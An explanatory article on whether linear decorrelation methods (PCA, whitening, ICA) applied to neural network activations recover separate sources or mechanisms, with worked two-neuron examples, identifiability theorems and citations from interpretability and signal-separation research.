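# Whether linear decorrelation of neural activations separates distinct mechanisms

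## Activations, mechanisms and decorrelation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Researchers who want to know how a trained network arrives at its outputs often start with these lists. One of their oldest tools is principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the numbers along new axes so that no two axes are correlated. Whitening does this and also puts all the axes on the same scale. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues.

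Uncorrelated axes of a network's activations sometimes correspond to separate mechanisms. Assuming that they always do can lead to serious errors, because a mechanism is defined by what the network does with its activations, which correlation does not measure.

### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) studies layers where this vector has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. An activation x with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a large sample of text gives a cloud of these points.

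A component is a direction in that space together with the score each activation gets along it. If the direction is a vector u of length one and the average activation is μ, the score of an activation x is uᵀ(x − μ), the sum of the products of matching entries in u and x − μ. A single neuron is the special case where u has a one in one position and zeros elsewhere.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. This makes neurons harder to use as units of study, although they are the obvious choice. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is roughly whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept, most often a direction. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis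 for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Another, plainer reason is geometrical. In the hidden units of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network and a building block of larger ones, each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives the neuron axes a special status. Language models also have a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. No neuron-by-neuron function of this kind acts on the residual stream, and a concept can lie along any direction in it.

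The standard tool for features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions. Its encoder computes f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and f has far more entries than x. Its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_d f + b_d. In the common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + β‖f‖₁

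where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by β, pushes most entries of f to zero. Sarawatula and Klindt train dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 directions on the two models above. PCA and whitening return at most d components. So if a layer does hold more than d features, neither method can give each feature a component of its own.

The case against using individual neurons as the units of analysis has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE directions. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate of about 70% for 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model.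 In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives a figure near 90%, counted over "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values taken separately). The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Still, anyone who proposes a new set of axes now has to show that it works better than the neurons.

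### Two things that go by the name of mechanism

The word "mechanism" causes part of the confusion over what PCA finds. Sometimes it means an underlying variable in the data, such as an object's colour or a token's position in a text, that makes activations vary from one input to the next. "Source" is the better word for that. A mechanism proper is a part of the network's computation that one can change while the other parts keep working as before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that researchers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for quantities that require different kinds of evidence, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

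A method can recover a source of variation in the activations without revealing anything about a mechanism. Suppose the brightness of a photograph shifts every activation in one layer of an animal classifier, and the later layers cancel the shift. A component that tracks brightness then captures a large, real source of variation in that layer, but none of the classifier's decisions depend on brightness.

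An analysis can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a computation that the network performs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP trained to make two separate yes-or-no judgements about a string of binary inputs, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network made both judgements without error on new examples, and its final step computed both from the second-to-last layer by linear classification. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only around 5%. The first several principal components sort the inputs by the easy feature and show little trace of the hard one, so someone who looked only at those components would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

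Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, because it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest has to do with nonlinear features, such as exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). A network can represent such a feature in several ways that no linear map turns into one another, and this tends to spread the feature's variance thinly over many dimensions. The original experiments appeared in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which singles out PCA as explicitly favouring high-variance features.

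### Covariance, PCA and whitening

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when there is no linear trend. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) gives the example that if single neurons stood for single concepts, one might expect high covariance between a neuron for gender and a neuron for income.

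Decorrelation is a linear change of coordinates that gives every pair of components zero covariance on a given dataset. PCA and whitening are two ways to decorrelate n activations from one layer.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean: x̃ = x − μ.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ x̃x̃ᵀ, summing over all n activations. Entry (i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, and the diagonal holds the variances.
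3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. This gives C = EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the eigenvectors, all of length one and at right angles to each other. D is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and λᵢ is the variance of the data along eigenvector i.
4. Rotate: y = Eᵀx̃. The covariance matrix of y is EᵀCE = D, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. PCA stops here. The first component lies along the direction of greatest variance, the next along the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on.
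5. Rescale: z = D^(−1/2)Eᵀx̃, which divides each score by its standard deviation √λᵢ. The covariance matrix of z is the identity, so every component has variance one. This is PCA whitening.

Sarawatula and Klindt apply these steps to language models. They divide by √(λᵢ + ε), where ε is a small constant, because some eigenvalues are so close to zero that dividing by their square roots would be numerically unstable.

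In a two-neuron example, Feucht generates toy activations from a covariance matrix with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8. Its eigenvalues are about 3.73 and 0.67, with eigenvectors (0.27, −0.96) and (0.96, 0.27), so the first component accounts for 85% of the variance. An activation at (1, −1) after centring has PCA scores of 1.23 and 0.69. Dividing each score by the standard deviation along its component gives 0.64 and 0.84. The second score is now larger because a displacement of 0.69 along the second axis, where the data vary less, is more unusual than one of 1.23 along the first.

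ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening also rotates the result back with E, so the full transformation is ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ, or C^(−1/2). The same activation then lands at (0.98, −0.39), much nearer to where it began. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer proved in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015) that, of all whitening transformations, ZCA keeps the data closest to the original in average squared distance, while PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few components. According to *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), people can still recognise a picture after ZCA whitening but not after PCA whitening. Both versions have the same covariance matrix, since whitened data stay white under any rotation.

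### Uncorrelated, independent, separately manipulable

Writers on interpretability often run three properties of a pair of components together.

| Property | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrelated | Their covariance on the dataset is zero | One score is −1, 0 or 1 for a negative, neutral or positive review; the other is 0 for a neutral review and 1 for any other. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the covariance is zero |
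| Independent | Knowing one value gives no information about the other: p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂) | A program draws an object's colour and its position separately at random, and each score tracks one of them |
| Separately manipulable | Changing one inside the running network changes its own effect and leaves the other's alone | Pushing one score moves a sentence from present to past tense while its sentiment stays as it was |

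Independent components with finite variance are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated components can still be dependent. The two review scores are uncorrelated, yet both come from a single source, sentiment, and the first must be 0 whenever the second is 0.

Two variables can be separately manipulable even when they are correlated, and therefore dependent. If the people in a house switch on the lamp and the heater together on winter evenings, the two are strongly correlated, but each still has its own switch. Independence does not guarantee separate manipulability either. Colour and position may be independent in a set of images, but if a later layer responds only to the product of their scores, changing the colour score also changes the effect of the position score.

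To test whether a component corresponds to a distinct mechanism, researchers change it while the network runs and measure the effect downstream. Ablation removes the component's contribution, usually by setting its score to zero or to its average over the dataset. Ablating to the average replaces the activation x with x − (uᵀx̃)u, where u is the component's unit direction and x̃ is x minus its dataset mean. Steering instead pushes the activation along u, replacing x with x + αu for a chosen strength α. Because principal components are orthogonal, changing the score of one never changes the score of another, whatever the network. The test therefore depends on how the intervention changes what later layers produce.

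For other decorrelated components, the direction used to measure a score can differ from the direction that changes it. Adding one unit to a PCA-whitened score moves the activation by √λᵢ along eigenvector i, which is also the direction used to measure the score. For ZCA, the measuring directions are the rows of C^(−1/2) and the moving directions are the columns of C^(1/2), and these generally differ. A steering result for such a component is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which direction the experimenter moved the activation along.

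Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort evidence, with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that association shows only that one can decode refusal from the layer. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is interventional evidence of an effect under the tested conditions, but it isn't enough to call the layer the refusal mechanism. Counterfactual claims are harder still to support, because they concern what the model would have done on one particular prompt had its activations been different. Zero covariance and independence are both associational evidence, the lowest rung of the ladder.

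In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) label sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They then steer the feature most closely tied to one of these concepts and measure the effect on all four. Most of the features respond to a single concept, but steering one often shifts several.

The covariance matrix C depends only on the chosen inputs and on the network up to the layer in question. Deleting every later layer would leave C, E and D unchanged, even though nothing would remain that could use the components. Zero correlation therefore implies separate manipulability only under further assumptions about how the sources vary across the dataset, how they combine to form the activations, and which directions the later layers respond to. The choice of inputs alone can prevent separation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which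 sentiment and topic always change together, where even a method with a mathematical guarantee of recovery will not return the two separately. The remaining question is which assumptions of these three kinds are enough to make uncorrelated components separately manipulable, and whether real networks satisfy them.

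## Two mixed sources: what covariance can reveal

Two sources and two neurons are enough to show where decorrelation falls short. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources, each with mean zero and variance one, and let the two neurons have activations

x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂.

The source s₂ drives both neurons, while s₁ drives only the first. In matrix form, x = As, where the mixing matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Source s₁ moves the activations along A's first column, (1, 0), and s₂ moves them along the second, (1, 1). These directions are 45° apart.

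Variances of independent quantities add, so x₁ has variance 2 and x₂ has variance 1. Their covariance is 1, the variance of the source they share. The covariance matrix C therefore has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues solve (2 − λ)(1 − λ) − 1 = 0, which gives 2.618 and 0.382, with eigenvectors (0.851, 0.526) and (−0.526, 0.851). Projecting the activations onto these gives the PCA scores, y₁ = 0.851s₁ + 1.376s₂ and y₂ = −0.526s₁ + 0.325s₂. Dividing the scores by their standard deviations, 1.618 and 0.618, gives the whitened components:

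z₁ = 0.526s₁ + 0.851s₂

z₂ = −0.851s₁ + 0.526s₂

Both components still contain both sources, and their covariance is zero only because the sources' contributions cancel. The source s₁ contributes 0.526 × (−0.851) = −0.447, and s₂ contributes 0.851 × 0.526 = 0.447.

Whitening has made s₂ harder to read from a single component. The neuron x₂ was a perfect copy of s₂, but the best whitened component for s₂, z₁, has a correlation of only 0.851 with it. Steering with z₁ also affects both sources. Adding one unit to z₁ changes the activations in the same way as raising s₁ by 0.526 and s₂ by 0.851, so if one mechanism in the later layers responds to s₁ and another to s₂, the change disturbs both.

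### The rotation that whitening leaves open

The whitened components are a rotation of the sources. If every input is plotted at (s₁, s₂) and again at (z₁, z₂), the second cloud of points is the first one rotated clockwise by 58.3°, with no stretching or shearing. Anyone who knew the angle could recover the sources by rotating the second cloud back.

The same holds for any number of sources and any invertible mixing. Let W be a whitening matrix, so that z = Wx = WAs. The sources have identity covariance, so the covariance of z is WA(WA)ᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity, so WA is orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) uses this step to turn the search for an arbitrary mixing matrix into a search for an orthogonal one.

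The covariance doesn't help with that second search. For any orthogonal matrix Q, the components Qz have covariance matrix QQᵀ, which is again the identity. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) recount in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis, where they call it the factor rotation indeterminacy.

Whitening still removes about half of the unknowns, because it leaves only an orthogonal matrix to find. A k × k mixing matrix has k² unknown entries, while an orthogonal one has only k(k − 1)/2 free parameters, as Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. The number of unknowns falls from four to one (a single angle) with two neurons, and from 589,824 to 294,528 with 768 neurons.

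What remains unknown can matter a great deal for how one reads the network. Define two new variables, t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. They are uncorrelated and have variance one, just like the original sources, and the same activations are

x₁ = 1.414t₁ and x₂ = 0.707t₁ + 0.707t₂.

The covariance matrix still has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), but the connections from sources to neurons have changed. In the original account, one source drives both neurons and the other drives only the first. In the new account, one source drives both neurons and the other drives only the *second*. The two accounts differ on which neuron is driven by only one source, and on whether any source can move the first neuron without moving the second. An experimenter who could vary the sources could determine which account is right, but the covariance matrix alone gives no basis for choosing.

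Changing the whitening method does not solve this problem. ZCA whitening gives 0.894s₁ + 0.447s₂ and −0.447s₁ + 0.894s₂, a rotation of 26.6° from the sources instead of 58.3°. These components are closer to the sources only because ZCA keeps its components close to the neurons, which happen to lie fairly near the sources in this example.

### When PCA recovers the sources

Under some conditions, the covariance does suffice. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) worked these out for trained image encoders in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They studied when a method that searches activations without labels will find the factors that generated the images, such as an object's shape or colour. They call these sources identifiable if the method is guaranteed to return each one separately, up to order and scale (a negative scale flips the sign).

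Their theorem for PCA, in the notation used here, has these conditions:

- The sources are uncorrelated, and their variances are non-zero and all different.
- The activations are x = As, where the columns of A have length one and are at right angles to each other.

If a matrix M also has orthonormal columns and makes the entries of Mx uncorrelated, those entries are the sources, up to order and sign. The sources need not be independent, and their distributions can have any shape.

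The matrix Q = MA is orthogonal because M and A both are. The covariance matrix of Mx is QVQᵀ, where V is the diagonal matrix of the source variances. If QVQᵀ is also diagonal, every row of Q is an eigenvector of V. When the source variances all differ, the eigenvectors of V all lie along the coordinate axes, so every row of Q has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1, and picks out a single source.

The two-neuron example breaks both conditions, since the source directions are 45° apart and the variances are equal. Making the variances unequal is not enough for PCA to separate the sources. If s₁ has variance 4, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 5.236 and 0.764, and the first PCA score is 0.973s₁ + 1.203s₂. About 28% of that score's variance comes from s₂. PCA always returns perpendicular axes, which cannot separate two sources whose directions are 45° apart. Leemann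 and colleagues themselves consider orthogonality a strong condition for an embedding.

Setting x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂ fixes the directions but leaves the variances equal. Each neuron now carries exactly one source, but the covariance matrix is the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector and PCA cannot identify the source axes. In a finite sample, sampling noise determines which axes PCA returns. For example, if the sample variances are 1.02 and 0.99 and the sample covariance is 0.02, the first principal component is 0.894s₁ + 0.447s₂, which is tilted 26.6° from the s₁ axis.

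Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, describe the result as randomly rotated axes within each group of components that share a variance. They also warn that the eigenvalues of real data are never exactly equal, so the software can return the same rotated axes every time it runs on the same data. This repeatability is therefore no evidence that the components are the sources. A fresh sample is a better test, because its noise will rotate the axes differently.

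When the theorem's conditions hold, PCA whitening keeps the sources separate, because it only rescales the principal components. ZCA's extra rotation mixes the sources again, unless each source already had its own neuron.

### When ICA recovers the sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the demand for right angles. It whitens the data and then looks for the rotation that makes the components as non-Gaussian as possible, which under the model also makes them independent. Leemann and colleagues adapt a classic result that Pierre Comon published in 1994:

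- The sources are independent, with non-zero variances, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The activations are x = As, where A has full rank, so the source directions are linearly independent but can lie at any angle.

If a matrix M makes the entries of Mx mutually independent, those entries are the sources, up to order, sign and scale. This holds in the example even though the source directions are 45° apart and the variances are equal.

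ICA cannot determine the sizes of the sources, because doubling a source and halving its column of the mixing matrix A leaves the activations unchanged. By convention, every recovered source has variance one, so ICA cannot rank its components by variance as PCA does.

Kanavati and colleagues illustrate how the two theorems differ when the mixing is a pure rotation. If the data fill a tilted rectangle or ellipse, the long axis shows how to straighten it, so variance is enough. A tilted square has equal variance in every direction, but its corners still show the tilt, so independence is enough. Gaussian sources with equal variances form a circular cloud that looks the same from every angle, so neither variance nor independence can reveal the rotation.

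The directions cannot be linearly independent when a layer carries more sources than it has neurons, as under superposition. For example, suppose two neurons carry three independent sources, with x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃. Any linear readout w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + (w₁ + w₂)s₃. Removing any two sources requires setting both weights to zero, which also removes the third, so no linear component can isolate any of them. Forré proves that the directions are still identifiable in such a case, provided that no two are parallel and no source is Gaussian, but knowing the directions does not provide a linear component for each source.

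The independence condition can be relaxed slightly. Ribot and colleagues found that the weakest condition that still determines the mixing is pairwise mean independence, where the average of each source stays the same whatever value any one other source takes. Two sources whose magnitudes rise and fall together but whose signs are independent satisfy this condition, even though they are dependent. If the condition fails for even one ordered pair of sources, the mixing can in general no longer be identified from the higher-order statistics that Ribot and colleagues use.

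The two review scores from earlier, one for sentiment and one for whether a review is neutral, fail in this way. The sentiment score averages 0 whatever the neutrality score is, but the neutrality score averages 1 when sentiment is 0 and 0 otherwise. Weakening independence also requires the sources to be "sufficiently general" in a stricter sense than being non-Gaussian. With fourth-order statistics, for instance, their fourth cumulants (a measure of shape that for unit-variance sources equals the excess kurtosis defined below) must all differ.

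Neither theorem covers sources that are correlated or that the layer expresses nonlinearly. When the mixing is nonlinear, components can be fully independent and still be mixtures of the sources, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains.

### Independent outputs with shared causes

The limit of one Gaussian source affects what independence can establish. Two sources, s₁ and s₂, each causally affect both their sum, u = s₁ + s₂, and their difference, v = s₁ − s₂. Raising s₁ raises both u and v, while raising s₂ raises u and lowers v. The covariance of u and v is the variance of s₁ minus the variance of s₂, so it is zero when the variances are equal.

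If both sources are Gaussian with variance one, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a 45° rotation leaves it unchanged. That rotation gives u and v, up to scale and a reflection, so u and v are independent, just as s₁ and s₂ are. Knowing the sum therefore gives no information about the difference, even though both are produced by the same two sources.

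The same argument applies to the two wirings above, because t₁ and t₂ are the sum and the difference, up to scale and sign. With Gaussian sources, both wirings predict exactly the same distribution of activations, so neither more data nor a better statistic could tell them apart.

Now let each source be −1 or 1 with equal chance. Then (u, v) is equally likely to be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2). One of the two is always zero, so their product is always zero and they are uncorrelated, as before. But they are dependent, because v must be 0 when u is 2 or −2, and must be 2 or −2 when u is 0.

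Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved in the 1950s that the Gaussian case is the only exception of its kind. *DirectLiNGAM* (2011), which uses the theorem to work out the causal order of variables, states it for two weighted sums of the same independent sources:

y₁ = α₁s₁ + … + α_q s_q and y₂ = β₁s₁ + … + β_q s_q.

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then every source with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian, so even one shared non-Gaussian source makes the sums dependent.

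A simple argument shows why, at least for the sum and the difference. It follows the method of a short proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues and assumes that the sources have smooth densities that are never zero. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities. Since s₁ = (u + v)/2 and s₂ = (u − v)/2, the log density of (u, v) is, up to a constant,

ℓ₁((u + v)/2) + ℓ₂((u − v)/2).

If u and v are independent, this expression is a function of u plus a function of v, so its mixed derivative with respect to u and v is zero. That derivative is (ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂))/4, which is zero for every combination of s₁ and s₂ only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian with equal variances.

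So two components of a network's activations can be independent and still share a cause. Ruling out a shared cause requires assuming that the components are linear mixtures of independent sources and that any source they might share is non-Gaussian. Silva and Shimizu (2015), in *Learning Instrumental Variables with Non-Gaussianity Assumptions*, use similar assumptions to rule out common causes in linear causal models with independent, non-Gaussian error terms. They regress two variables on suitable other measurements and check whether the residuals are independent. If they are, then except for a vanishingly small set of coefficient values, no unblocked hidden common cause connects the variables.

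### Finding the rotation from non-Gaussianity

Excess kurtosis is a convenient measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For a variable z with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of z⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, usually negative for flat distributions, and usually positive for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails.

It behaves very simply under mixing. Take independent sources s₁ and s₂ with variance one and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, and weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1, so that the mixture also has variance one. The excess kurtosis of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is then w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂. If both sources have the same kurtosis κ, the component z₁ has

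0.526⁴κ + 0.851⁴κ = 0.076κ + 0.524κ = 0.6κ.

The same sum applies to z₂, so each whitened component has a kurtosis of 0.6κ, closer to the Gaussian value of zero than the sources' κ. If the axes are rotated so that a component lies at an angle φ from the s₁ axis, its kurtosis is (cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ)κ. This falls to 0.5κ at 45°, where the components are the scaled sum and difference of the sources. It returns to κ only at 0° and 90° (and their opposites), where the component is one source alone. ICA can therefore rotate the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. Forré proves more generally that the kurtosis is always farthest from zero at a single source, one with the most extreme kurtosis.

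Hyvärinen and colleagues connect this with the central limit theorem. Adding independent variables makes the result more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian direction is the one that mixes the sources least.

Mixing also leaves a trace in the squares of the components. The same algebra shows that the squares of the sum and the difference have a correlation of κ/(4 + κ). The table lists this correlation and the kurtosis of z₁ for four kinds of source, using source kurtoses from Forré.

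| Both sources | Excess kurtosis of each source | Excess kurtosis of z₁ | Correlation between (s₁ + s₂)² and (s₁ − s₂)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 or 1 with equal chance | −2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.72 | −0.43 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 3 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

Sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian are identifiable in theory but hard to separate in practice. With κ = 0.1, the correlation between the squares is about 0.024, and it takes nearly 7,000 independent samples for a value that small to be two standard errors from zero. A source that is the sum of many small influences may well be this close to Gaussian.

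A non-Gaussian variable can have zero kurtosis. Forré's example is a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability. Two such sources meet the conditions of the ICA theorem, but a search based on kurtosis could not separate them because every rotation gives zero kurtosis. Separating them would require a different measure of non-Gaussianity.

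ICA can still separate the sources when one of them is Gaussian, because whitening puts the source axes at right angles. In two dimensions, finding the axis of the non-Gaussian source therefore also fixes the other axis, even if that source is Gaussian. If two of many sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover all the others, but the two Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

### Finding the rotation from a change of conditions

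Gaussian sources are not a lost cause if their variances change. Suppose a researcher whitens the two-neuron example on one set of inputs, keeps that transformation fixed, and then feeds the network a second set in which s₁ has variance 2 while s₂ still has variance 1. Photographs with more varied lighting might do this to a source that tracks brightness. On the new inputs,

Cov(z₁, z₂) = −0.447 × 2 + 0.447 × 1 = −0.447.

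The components z₁ and z₂ are now correlated, because one of the two terms that cancelled in their covariance has doubled. Their variances become 1.276 and 1.724. The new covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, with eigenvectors (0.526, −0.851) and (0.851, 0.526). Projecting z onto the first eigenvector gives 0.526z₁ − 0.851z₂ = s₁, and projecting it onto the second gives s₂. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the source variances have changed.

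This does not depend on the shape of the distributions. *Blind source separation of non-stationary sources using second-order statistics* makes the general point for signals over time that covariances alone can separate sources whose power varies, as it does in speech, but not sources whose statistics stay constant and whose successive values are independent. The variances must change by different factors. If both double, the covariance matrix of z is twice the identity, and every rotation fits as well as before. *Blind source separation for non-stationary random fields* (2021) gives the exact condition for data that vary across space: there must be two locations for which the ratio of a source's variance at one to its variance at the other is different for every source.

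Correlation over time can reveal mixing, just as a change of variance can. If s₁ has correlation ρ₁ with its own previous value and s₂ has correlation ρ₂, and the sources are otherwise unrelated, then the covariance between z₁ now and z₂ one step earlier is −0.447(ρ₁ − ρ₂). This covariance is nonzero whenever ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ, which shows that z₁ and z₂ are still mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues list non-Gaussianity, changing variance and correlation over time as the three classic ways to separate linear mixtures.

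Parra and Sajda (2003), in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, showed that one calculation covers all three routes. It finds the axes that diagonalise both the ordinary covariance matrix and a second symmetric matrix, and only the second matrix depends on the route. They recovered the same sources under the different assumptions, both from artificial mixtures of speech and from recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They also warned that the method is not robust to errors in estimating the matrices. In the two-neuron example, if the variance of s₁ rises by 5% instead of doubling, the covariance between z₁ and z₂ is only −0.022, which is smaller in magnitude than the sampling error of about 0.03 with 1,000 inputs.

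Two covariance matrices always have a common set of diagonalising axes, even if the method's assumptions are false. If the second set of inputs also changes how the sources combine, or makes them correlated with each other, the calculation still finds components with zero covariance on both sets. A third set of inputs can test the model. If the model is right, the axes found from the first two sets should also leave the components uncorrelated on the third.

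## One source behind several uncorrelated components

In most of the mixtures above, some rotation of the whitened components would have given each source its own component. Often, however, no such rotation exists, and a single source affects several uncorrelated components whichever decorrelated axes are chosen. This can happen when neurons respond nonlinearly to one variable, when one variable scales the responses of many neurons, when a signal reaches different neurons at slightly different times, or when a common cause adds to influences specific to each neuron.

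### Nonlinear functions of one variable

Let x be a standard normal variable, and let one neuron's activation be x and another's x² − 1. Both have mean zero, so their covariance is the average of x(x² − 1), which is the average of x³ minus the average of x. Both averages are zero because the distribution is symmetric. The variances are 1 and 2, so PCA returns each neuron as its own component, even though the first activation completely determines the second.

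A third neuron with activation x³ − 3x has zero covariance with both of the others, and the series (the Hermite polynomials) is infinite. A layer of 768 neurons could therefore have 768 uncorrelated components that are all functions of a single number.

The covariance is zero here only because of the inputs. If x has mean 1 instead, the covariance of the first two neurons is 2, and PCA rotates them into components with variances of about 6.70 and 0.30. Both components are still functions of x alone.

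A single angle θ can also produce two uncorrelated components, cos θ and sin θ. If θ is equally likely to be any angle, their covariance is half the average of sin 2θ, which is zero. But both depend on θ, so turning it from 45° to 75° lowers the cosine from 0.71 to 0.26 and raises the sine from 0.71 to 0.97. An experimenter can still change one component without changing the other, but this may create an activation that no angle produces. For example, at θ = 0 the pair is (1, 0), and adding 0.5 to the cosine gives (1.5, 0), which lies off the unit circle. The later layers' response to such a point may have little to do with how they normally use the angle.

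ICA does not help with either pair. If two components are independent, any value of one can occur with any value of the other. The points of the first pair lie on a parabola and those of the second on a circle, and no rotation of either curve has that property.

### A shared gain

Let n₁ and n₂ be independent variables with mean zero and variance one, and let g be a positive variable independent of both. Two neurons have activations y₁ = gn₁ and y₂ = gn₂. In an image classifier, n₁ and n₂ might reflect two patterns in a photograph, and g could reflect the photograph's contrast.

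The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is the average of g² times the averages of n₁ and n₂, which is zero. Their squares do covary:

Cov(y₁², y₂²) = E[g⁴] − (E[g²])² = Var(g²),

where E denotes an average. Suppose g is 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. Then g² is 1 or 9, and its variance is 16. If n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian, y₁² and y₂² each have variance 98, so the correlation between them is 0.16.

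No weighted sum of y₁ and y₂ is correlated with the gain g, because every such sum averages zero whatever the value of g. The gain affects only the overall size of the activations. With 100 such components sharing one gain, the average of their squares would typically fall within about 14% of g².

When n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian, the cloud of points is also rotationally symmetric. Its excess kurtosis is 1.92 in every direction, so ICA cannot distinguish one rotation from another, even though no projection of the cloud is Gaussian.

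A shared gain may not affect the network much, because many language models rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer, which removes any gain shared by all its entries.

### Small differences in timing

In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) encountered the timing problem in recordings from monkeys. The animals felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The data covered 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

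Demixed PCA uses the experimenter's labels to look for components that each vary with only one thing, such as the stimulus or the decision. It did this well. On an index where 1 means that all of a component's variance comes from one such category, the first 15 components averaged 0.97, against 0.76 for ordinary PCA and 0.55 for single neurons. But the second and third decision components looked very much like the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. The supplement explains why, with a simplified case:

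1. A population of neurons carries one bell-shaped signal z(t), and neuron i expresses it with strength aᵢ. If all the neurons respond at the same moment, the activations are x(t) = az(t), and PCA finds a single component.
2. Now let neuron i respond with a small time shift τᵢ, so that xᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ).
3. For small shifts, z(t + τᵢ) is approximately z(t) + τᵢz′(t), where z′ is the derivative of z. With b for the vector whose entries are aᵢτᵢ, this gives x(t) ≈ az(t) + bz′(t).
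4. The covariance matrix is then approximately aaᵀΣz² + bbᵀΣz′², summing over time. If a and b are at right angles, they are its eigenvectors, and the second component has the shape of z′.

The cross term in step 4 disappears because it contains the sum of z(t)z′(t). This product is the derivative of z²/2, so it adds up to zero for any signal that starts and ends at the same level. Kobak and colleagues assume for simplicity that a and b are at right angles, which restricts the argument little. The product aᵀb is the sum of aᵢ²τᵢ, and it becomes zero if the shifts τᵢ are measured from their average, weighted by aᵢ².

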